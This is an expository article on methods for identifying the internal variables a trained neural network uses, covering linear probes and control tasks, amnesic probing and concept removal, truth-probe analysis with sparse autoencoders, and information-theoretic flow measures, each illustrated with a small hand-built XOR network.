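# Methods for identifying the internal variables a trained neural network uses to solve a task

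## What it means for a network to use a variable

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by computing many intermediate numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its parts) until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Because nobody writes the rules that produce the intermediate numbers, the trained network comes with no documentation. An internal variable is a quantity that can be computed from these numbers, such as the running total in an addition or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Finding out which variables a network relies on is a central task of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains the behaviour of networks by examining their insides.

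Efforts to identify a trained network's internal variables are about as old as the training methods. When Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their work on backpropagation in 1986, they checked what their network had learned by inspecting every weight and intermediate number, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Modern language models are far too large for that. Researchers now take one of two approaches, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineering splits the network into parts and then asks what each part does. Concept-based work starts with a human concept and looks for parts that correspond to it. Both approaches tend to produce findings of the form "the network uses X", and what such a finding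 claims depends on what "uses" means.

### Units, layers and directions

A network is made of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves other totals unchanged. The unit's output for a given input is called its activation.

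Units come in layers, each taking its inputs from the layer before. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the next layer computes

$$h = f(Wx + b),$$

where W is the table of weights, b the list of biases and f the fixed function. The list h is the layer's hidden state. With d units it has d entries, so it is also a point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its hidden state with the same function at every step, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Anything it retains about earlier items must be in $h_{t-1}$. One can unroll such a network by treating each time step as another layer, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) allow for in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a separate hidden state for each position in the text. Each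 layer adds its results to these states, and a mechanism called attention moves information between positions.

A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of units. Mueller and colleagues write it as

$$d = \alpha h_i + \beta h_j + \dots + b,$$

with coefficients that stay the same on every input. A single unit is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. The coefficients are not part of the network. Somebody has to find them, and since there are infinitely many directions, nobody can try them all.

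Much current work assumes that networks represent properties of the input as directions, an idea that became popular through *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The assumption often holds, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a small recurrent network encodes a symbol's position in the sequence by the size of a vector, so that the positions form concentric shells. The survey also describes a case where whether a variable appeared to be represented linearly depended on how researchers defined it. In a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished white stones from black with 62 to 75% accuracy. When the variable was defined as "my stone" versus "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%.

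### A network small enough to check by hand

Disputes about evidence are easier to settle on a network whose workings are in plain view. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits. The task is to output A XOR B, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. C has nothing to do with it. The network has four hidden units:

h1 = h2 = A XOR B, h3 = C, h4 = A.

The output is 1 when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5, and otherwise 0. Units h3 and h4 have no outgoing weights. (A single ReLU unit cannot compute XOR straight from two bits, so imagine an earlier layer that does the preparatory work. The four units are where the methods will look.)

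| A | B | C | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This network uses A XOR B at its hidden layer, where it represents the variable twice. Unit h3 is irrelevant to the task. Unit h4 is easier to misinterpret. It holds a copy of A, which matters to the task and which the earlier layer must read from the input, but nothing downstream uses that copy.

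All eight inputs give different hidden states, so a flexible enough decoder with access to all four units can recover all three bits, and therefore any of the 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no functions of them. The output depends on only one of these functions, or two if "A and B match" counts separately from "A and B differ". Even B is recoverable, although no single unit holds it, because B = h1 XOR h4. But B is uncorrelated with each of the four units, so the best linear fit predicts one half for every input, and only a nonlinear decoder can recover B.

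### Decodable, used, and in what role

A variable is decodable if some reader can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network itself does. The evidence is a reader that succeeds on new inputs, usually a probe, a small model trained to predict the variable from activations. As the 256 functions suggest, this criterion can be very easy to meet, so a claim of decodability means little unless it specifies the reader. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the retina as an example. Its signals carry information about which object is in view, but a simple reader could recover that information only after a lot of further processing.

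A network uses a variable if its output depends on that variable through the network's normal computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between represented and used information one of its principles for the field. To show that information is used, the paper calls for selectively removing or changing it and checking whether later states or the output change as expected. Observing the network without intervening is not enough, because two quantities can vary together when both depend on a third, as *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) points out. A part can therefore carry information about the behaviour without contributing to it.

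This problem also occurs in networks that weren't built to demonstrate it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network trained to predict the next state of a physical system. A linear reader recovers the system's energy from its activations almost perfectly, but setting the decoded direction to another realistic energy value changed the prediction no more than a comparable change in a random direction did. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), the variable was the apparent expertise of a transformer's conversation partner. It was most decodable at layer 8, where changing it had no effect. The same change made past the network's midpoint had most of the expected effect. The study used one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers are unlikely to carry over, but the result shows that a claim that a network uses a variable is incomplete unless it specifies where in the network.

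*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes the case I find hardest to summarise in one word.

One study trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. Probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the position of the bracket due to close next. Removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Cutting the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on far-apart pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random link.

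Further interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that depth and distance both feed into the computation that picks the link. Baker and colleagues distinguish between a variable's effect on the network's outward behaviour and its effect on other internal parts, and these two senses of use give different answers here. The definition above counts only effects on the output. By that standard the removal test found no reliance on depth, but it did not show that depth has no effect inside the network. The experiments also cover only networks with two layers and one attention head, on tasks that depend on finding a single matching symbol, which may favour this sort of result.

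A variable's role is what it does in the computation, and a claim about its role is more specific still. Hu and colleagues warn that the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a part does. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing a certain song region stops the bird singing properly, while permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit. The effects differ because sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream. Baker and colleagues give a similar example in frogs. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum responds to moving dark spots and drives its strike at prey, but they still disagree about what exactly the activity there represents.

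In the four-unit network, forcing h1 and h2 to 0 always makes the output 0. This fits the true account, on which the pair holds A XOR B, but it also fits a false one, on which the pair is only an on-switch and the output's value comes from A. Forcing both units to 1 on an input with A = B = 0 separates the two accounts. The output should be 1 if the pair holds A XOR B and 0 if the pair is only an on-switch, and the network outputs 1. Hu and colleagues recommend this general procedure of stating the operation in advance, then deriving which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. Geiger and colleagues add that if a part represents something, it must also be able to misrepresent it, so forcing in a wrong value should produce the particular mistake that goes with that value.

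### Why a variable may sit across many units

In the four-unit network, each variable that matters has its own unit. Variables in trained networks are rarely separated this cleanly, and Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of part (unit, direction or whole layer) as a separate hypothesis.

Sometimes a network needs several units to represent one variable. Geiger and colleagues build a network that has to detect whether two input bits are the same. One unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and another computes ReLU(x2 − x1). The bits match exactly when the two activations are equal. Neither activation alone is enough to tell whether the bits match, because each is 0 when they match and also in one of the two cases where they differ.

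Sometimes a network represents a variable as a direction across several units rather than in a single unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a tiny network that tests whether two bits, p and q, are both 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so the first unit holds roughly 0.94p − 0.34q and the second holds roughly 0.34p + 0.94q. The output fires when the two units sum to more than 1.8, which happens only when both bits are 1 and the sum is 1.88. The network is always right, even though each unit mixes p and q. To recover p, we add 0.94 times the first unit to 0.34 times the second.

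Training often does little to prevent such blends, because the next layer's weights can undo a rotation. The fixed function f acts on each unit separately, which gives the unit axes some special status but does not force variables onto them. Geiger and other colleagues examined a network trained to determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They could match the expected variables to sets of units only after rotating the hidden layer.

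A layer can represent more properties than it has units if few of them are active at once. This is called superposition. Suppose two properties f1 and f2 are never negative and usually zero, and a single unit stores f1 − f2. A positive activation then indicates f1 and a negative one indicates f2, and this reading is wrong only when both are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an exact result for two properties in one dimension. As the properties become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half the variance of each. Because such a unit responds to unrelated properties, looking at its activation alone can easily suggest the wrong variable.

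### What "reliable" can mean

A method for finding variables can earn trust in several ways, and success in one does not guarantee the others.

Researchers can test a method on a network whose variables they already know, because they built the network by hand or compiled a short program into its weights. They check whether the method finds those variables, which gives a clearer result than any other test. But these networks are mostly small and artificial, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that concentrating on them may favour methods that fail on the systems people care about.

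Researchers can test a method's claim that a network uses a variable at a particular location by changing the value there and checking whether the output changes as the claim implies. This test works even when nobody knows the network's true variables, but it depends on how researchers make the change. Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another, can vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use.

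The findings can also hold on new inputs, including kinds not used in the search. Mueller and colleagues call this generality and note that researchers seldom measure it, partly because suitable test cases take careful work to build.

The four-unit network shows why one of these tests cannot replace another. If a researcher collects only inputs with B = 0, A XOR B equals A, so h1, h2 and h4 always agree, and observing activations alone gives no reason to prefer h1 to h4. Intervening shows that the network does not use h4, since changing h4 never alters the output. But interventions on these inputs cannot show whether h1 and h2 hold A or A XOR B, because both descriptions predict the same result for every intervention on the pair. Distinguishing them requires an input where B = 1.

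## Variables that can be decoded from activations

The easiest way to look for an internal variable is to train a probe for it. Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks to predict what was in the picture, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Probing is now routine, and most of the debate is about what a high score means.

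### Training and testing a probe

The researcher freezes the network, so that its weights stay as they are, and runs it on inputs with known labels. These might be sentences in which linguists have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on. For each word the researcher records the hidden state h at one layer. A linear probe turns that list of numbers into a probability for each label,

$$P(\text{label} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

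where A is a table of weights with one row per label, b is a list of constants, and softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts only A and b. For a yes-or-no variable, the result amounts to a direction in activation space plus a threshold along it. The researcher then scores the probe on inputs held out from its training and compares the score with that of always guessing the commonest label.

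A score above that baseline shows that a weighted sum of the activations carries information about the label, but the network may not use the variable.

In the four-unit XOR network, a linear probe for C puts all its weight on h3 and classifies every input correctly. A probe for A does the same with h4. Neither unit has outgoing weights, so neither can affect the output. A probe for A XOR B, which determines the output, is also 100% accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish it from A and C. More test data wouldn't help, because the hidden layer does encode A and C. Only B can't be decoded linearly, and a linear probe for it performs at chance.

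### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with a hidden layer may also learn the task itself instead of reading out a variable the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every occurrence of a word the same tag, chosen at random from the 45 tags used in the real part-of-speech task. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

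Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units gave 97.2% on real tags and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, was then the most popular way to restrict a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. In the XOR network, a linear probe can fit 104 of the 256 functions that a flexible probe can fit.

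Another safeguard is to probe an untrained network for comparison. Hewitt and Liang put a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings (vectors for individual words, without context), and a linear probe predicted parts of speech from it with 96.3% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. The second layer's 0.3-point lead over the random network is little evidence that it learned about parts of speech. But its selectivity was the highest of the three, at 31.4 against 20.6 for the random network, which suggests that probes on that layer rely less on recognising individual words.

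Later work kept these checks but interpreted them more carefully. *Pareto Probing* (2020) showed that a researcher can game accuracy alone or simplicity alone, and argued for considering the trade-off between them explicitly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the control task. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. By that measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control task relies on the false premise that a hidden state cannot encode random labels. Each word always receives the same random tag, so any state that preserves the word also determines the tag.

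Controls now tend to target the most likely shortcut in each dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on two language models to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control. The average gain in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

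### Labels that travel with something else

A selective probe can still detect the wrong variable. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 problems to the language model Qwen3-14B, 250 each from a deductive, an inductive and an abductive benchmark (abduction is inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear fit could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

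Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe was detecting format, but I don't think the subtraction can show that. Every deductive problem came from one benchmark, so subtracting out the benchmark also removes the reasoning type, and accuracy would have collapsed even if the network did represent types of reasoning. The study does show that the original 100% accuracy was worthless as evidence of such representations. In a more relevant but weak steering test, pushing hidden states from one type's average towards another's had no significantly larger effect than pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286).

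The better remedy is to test the probe on data where the label no longer correlates with the features that usually accompany it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes such a test by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes trained to predict whether a statement is true failed on negated sentences. Such failures have more than one explanation. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct did worse on unfamiliar datasets, especially those with long answers. New probes trained on each of those datasets still performed well, so the information was still present, but its relation to the activations had changed. The monitoring probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) have similar problems with long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

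Some probes transfer to new conditions. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a language model mixes up which items in its prompt go together. Fitted once and then frozen, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence by an average of 0.100 when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed.

### Properties the task never needed

Even when a probe passes all of these checks, the network may encode a variable that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of them only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on one such network and 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on the same amount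 of data with varied tense. Results for the grammatical number of subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on a different task. In a companion experiment, starting from random embeddings cut the tense score from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above the 50% baseline, and the score was still almost the same whether or not tense could help with the training task.

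One experiment trained networks to read two strings and decide whether both begin with the same letter, a or b. In one version, half of the strings also contain a c at a random later position, which has no bearing on the answer. Probes detected the c with accuracy well above chance. They were less accurate on networks with smaller hidden states, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks retain irrelevant information.

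### Removing a variable and measuring the damage

If decodability does not show use, an obvious next step is to delete the decodable variable and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Their deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe's direction is w, scaled to length 1, the method replaces every hidden state h with

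$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

which leaves nothing along w. It then trains a new probe on the altered states, removes that probe's direction too, and carries on until no linear probe does better than guessing the commonest label. The rest of the network then runs on the altered states. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results for the final layer, in per cent. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which is why the figure is so high.)

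| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

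Phrase boundaries can be decoded from BERT's hidden states, but deleting them did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion, although with only six points a correlation would have to be very strong to show up. The result for grammatical dependencies is doubtful because deleting that property removed 738 of the 768 directions in a hidden state, and deleting that many random directions did nearly as much damage.

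Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six cases. With INLP, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal in two of them, so those results do not support the claim that BERT uses those properties. They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average hidden state and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the label. For grammatical dependency, these methods deleted only 41 directions and left word prediction accuracy at 79.5% and 86.8%, while random removal of the same size left it at about 94%. The original conclusion therefore still holds, but removing the property lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points rather than 87.

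Deleting a variable can also delete others correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe trained to maximise the margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples, may put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would suffice for perfect accuracy. If the correlated feature helps to separate those nearest examples, giving it some weight widens the margin. They then built text classifiers that did not use a given concept and applied INLP to remove it. On synthetic text, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to 50%, the level of chance, at every level of correlation they tried. Amnesic probing would therefore have wrongly indicated that these classifiers relied on the concept.

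The same failure can be worked out by hand in the XOR network. When a probe for A is trained on all eight inputs, its direction is h4 alone. Deleting h4 never changes the output, so the researcher correctly concludes that the network doesn't use the copy of A. If the probe is trained only on inputs with B = 0, where h1, h2 and h4 are always equal, the usual penalty on large weights makes it spread its weight evenly over the three units. Deleting that direction sets h1 and h2 to 0 when A = 1 and B = 0, which makes the output wrong. Accuracy over all eight inputs drops to 75%, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses the copy of A. Mean projection finds the same direction here, so being precise about the number of directions doesn't fix the problem. The probe needs training data that includes inputs where the three units differ.

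Another response is to change the variable's value instead of deleting it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in BERT on a subject-verb agreement task. They used separately trained probes to measure how fully each method changed the target property and how little it disturbed another, then combined the two scores into one with a maximum of 1. In the final layer, INLP, which deletes the property, scored 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves the state to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 0.83. Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion has no well-defined target, since no English sentence has a subject without a number. For the same reason, the scoring probes were not trained on such states, which makes the comparison a little unfair to INLP.

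### A truth probe taken apart

A probe's direction can affect a network's output even when many of the features it weights do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to give incorrect True or False answers. They took an established truth probe at layer 20 and broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, here of 16,384 features. They then ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and by how strongly a small change in it would shift the model's output between True and False. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

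Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. "Shared" features in the table are those near the top of both rankings.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
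| 16 features with the strongest estimated effect | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The title overstates the result. Removing the probe's direction changed almost a fifth of the answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. The second row is stronger evidence of this, because its features were selected using only the probe's score, adjusted for how active each feature is. But a probe's weights are not a reliable list of causes, because a feature can align well with the probe and hardly ever be active.

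The gap between shared features and those that ranked high only for the probe also narrowed on held-out data, where the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, respectively. The flips don't demonstrate control over honesty, since 86 of the 90 flips in a sample of 800 statements went from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

The study covers one model, one layer and one kind of question. An attempt to repeat the analysis on a probe for cheating in code failed early because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted a logistic-regression truth probe with different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely between the weakest and the strongest penalty. Probes that perform equally well can therefore give the most weight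 to quite different features.

### What a failed probe is worth

Once the activations are saved, fitting a linear probe takes little computation, so a researcher can scan every layer for dozens of candidate variables before trying interventions. Interventions sometimes support a candidate found this way. In *Legible Failures*, nudging the activations towards the probe's answer whenever that answer disagreed with the model's output raised accuracy on all eight models tested.

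Ravichander and colleagues point out that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. If a linear probe with plenty of training data cannot beat the baseline for one variable but can decode others from the same hidden states, that is good evidence that no direction at that layer carries the variable. Elazar and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model cannot use information that a probe decodes no better than chance. This is true only if the model can do no more with the information than the probe can, and later layers are usually more powerful than a linear probe.

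A linear probe can fail to find a property that a layer still encodes. In one set of experiments, removing coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers left linear probes there unable to find it, yet probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal, because those layers had rebuilt the property from the remaining information. Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear edits worked better than linear ones in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, and suggest that earlier layers may encode properties less linearly. A nonlinear probe's failure is stronger evidence that a property is absent, but nonlinear probes need more data and may fail because they have too little. A probe can also fail because its labels don't match the variable the network uses. In the Othello network, "white" and "black" were much harder to decode than "mine" and "yours".

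Even when a linear probe correctly shows that no direction in a layer carries a variable, the result applies only to that layer. No direction in the XOR network's hidden layer carries B, but flipping B always flips the output because the earlier layer has already combined B with A.

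## Variables that carry information from input to output

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the network. Information theory avoids this dependence by measuring everything the best possible decoder could recover, and several researchers have used it to follow a variable through a network from input to output. Their methods need only recordings of the activations, so they suit systems that are hard to alter, such as a human brain, but they can't show directly what a network would do if one of its internal values changed.

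### Information in bits

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant has an entropy of 0. Write H(X | Y) for the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information between X and Y is the reduction,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third quantity Z:

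$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z).$$

In the four-unit XOR network, h4 copies A, so I(B; h4) = 0. But B = h1 XOR h4, so I(B; h4 | h1) = 1 bit. Together, h1 and h4 carry information about B that neither carries alone, which is called synergy. The opposite is redundancy. Units h1 and h2 each carry the full bit about A XOR B, so the pair carries no more than either does alone.

### Following a message

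Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, sought to define what it means for a connection to carry information about a chosen variable M, the message. They had the brain in mind, but their model covers any network whose parts send each other signals in discrete steps. They wanted a definition under which, if no connection carries information about M at some step, none carries it later. A method for language models called information flow routes shares the name but scores connections by their contribution to the next state, not by mutual information.

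Defining a signal X as carrying information about a message M when their mutual information I(M; X) is positive can fail to track M through a network. Suppose M is a fair bit that enters the network, and another part of the network generates an independent fair bit Z. The network sends M XOR Z along one connection and Z along another, and the receiver takes the XOR of the two to recover M. Neither signal alone has any mutual information with M, so by this definition neither connection carries information about M, even though the receiver recovers M from the two signals together.

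When a network masks M with a random bit Z, M XOR Z gives no information about M by itself, but it does when Z is known. Conditioning on one other signal can therefore detect this information. This method fails if the network masks M with two random bits. Conditioning on all the other signals at the same step handles two masks but fails when every signal has a duplicate, because a signal adds no information once its copy is known.

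Venkatesh and colleagues therefore allow any set of other signals. A signal $X_i$ has M-information flow if there is some set S of other signals at the same step, possibly empty, for which

$$I(M; X_i \mid X_S) > 0.$$

The proof that this definition has the desired property rests on the chain rule, which splits the information in a whole step into a sum:

$$I(M; X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(M; X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1}).$$

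If no signal has M-information flow, every term is zero and the signals are jointly independent of M. The network computes the next step's signals from these signals and from noise that is independent of M, so the next step's signals are also independent of M.

If the output depends on M, an unbroken path of connections with M-information flow must lead from the input to the output. If there were no such path, one could divide the network into the parts that such paths reach from the input and the parts they don't, and no connection from the first group to the second would have M-information flow. At each time step in turn, every part in the second group would then compute from signals that are independent of M. The output is in the second group, so it couldn't depend on M.

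This guarantee holds only if every signal is recorded. If some signals pass through unrecorded parts, information about M can disappear from the recordings at one step and reappear at a later one. When the signals at one step contain information about M that the recorded signals at the previous step together lacked, something unrecorded must have supplied it. But this check can miss an unrecorded part whose signals duplicate recorded ones, even if the output depends on that part.

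The definition also assigns M-information flow to the random bit Z, which was not computed from M. Venkatesh and colleagues call the source of Z an orphan, because flow leaves it but none enters. They argue that no observational measure can avoid this. M XOR Z and Z are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and together they determine M, so swapping them changes none of the statistics, and any measure calculated from those statistics must treat them alike.

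### Influence without a message

Neuroscientists had long used other tools to trace information flow. One time series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in 2000, expresses the same idea in bits:

$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y_t; X_{\text{past}} \mid Y_{\text{past}}).$$

Neither measure includes M, so both can show that one part's activity helps to predict another's, but not what the shared information is about.

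Granger causality can indicate the wrong direction of information flow. In an example from Venkatesh and colleagues, Alice knows a number M and sends it to Bob over a noisy line. Bob sends his estimate back over a noiseless line. From then on, Alice sends only the error in Bob's latest estimate, and Bob corrects the estimate by a shrinking fraction of what he receives. After i rounds, his estimate is M plus the average of i noise terms, so it converges on M. The message goes from Alice to Bob, but Bob's transmissions allow perfect prediction of what Alice sends next, while noise prevents perfect prediction of Bob's transmissions from Alice's. Granger causality is therefore infinite from Bob to Alice and finite from Alice to Bob.

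M-information flows in both directions here, so its presence doesn't show which way the message is traveling either. The amount of flow is more informative. Given Bob's previous estimate, Alice's correction initially carries almost all the information about M, and this amount falls as the estimate improves. Over the same period, the information about M in Bob's transmissions grows. Bob's transmissions also add nothing about M for someone who has all of Alice's earlier ones, while Alice's can still add information for someone who has all of Bob's earlier ones.

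Transfer entropy fails to track the message in the XOR network because each unit computes once per input and has no past. Without a past, transfer entropy reduces to mutual information between pairs of variables. This is 1 bit between the input A and h4 but 0 bits between A and h1, even though the network computes h1 from A. A researcher tracing A this way would follow it into h4, which does not pass it on.

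### The unread unit

M-information flow does not fully solve this problem. The table shows which hidden units of the XOR network have this flow for each of four messages.

| Message | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | no | yes | no |
| A XOR B | yes | yes | no | no |

Unit h4 has flow about B because I(B; h4 | h1) = 1 bit, even though h4 holds only A and no later unit takes it as input. This is another case of the orphan problem, with A as the mask. The outcome is worse for the message A, because h4 is the only unit with flow and the two units that drive the output have none. The path guarantee doesn't help, since it applies only when the output has information about the message, and the output, A XOR B, is independent of A alone and of B alone.

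The last row gives the right answer. Venkatesh and colleagues allow the message to be defined at the output, and when the message is A XOR B, only h1 and h2 have flow. But to choose that message, the researcher must already have the right variable in mind. M-information flow can help locate a candidate variable once the researcher has supplied it.

If two messages are correlated across the chosen inputs, a signal can have flow about both even when the network uses only one. In the XOR network with only B = 0 inputs, for example, h1, h2 and h4 all have flow about both A and A XOR B. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend designing inputs so that the messages of interest are independent, or selecting trials afterwards to make them so.

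### Does flow predict the effect of an intervention?

The follow-up paper *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives two counterexamples. In the first, an unread feature like h4 can have a large flow even though removing it changes nothing. In the second, a unit with no flow controls whether the message gets through.

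Suppose one unit holds the message M, which is 0 or 1, and another holds an independent value W, which is 0 or −2 with equal probability. The output is ReLU(M + W), which equals M when W = 0 and is always 0 when W = −2. W carries no information about M, whatever else one conditions on, so its unit has no M-information flow. Yet fixing W at 0 makes the output always equal M, which raises the mutual information between M and the output from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

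Since flow neither implies an effect nor is necessary for one, Venkatesh and colleagues tested how well it predicts effects in practice. They defined the amount of flow at a unit as the maximum of I(M; X | X_S) over all sets S of other units in its layer. They then gave each outgoing connection a value by multiplying this amount by the absolute value of the connection's weight. In the XOR network, h4's outgoing connections get a value of zero because their weights are zero. If h4 instead fed a later unit that had no effect on the rest of the network, the connection to that unit would get a nonzero value even though it didn't affect the output.

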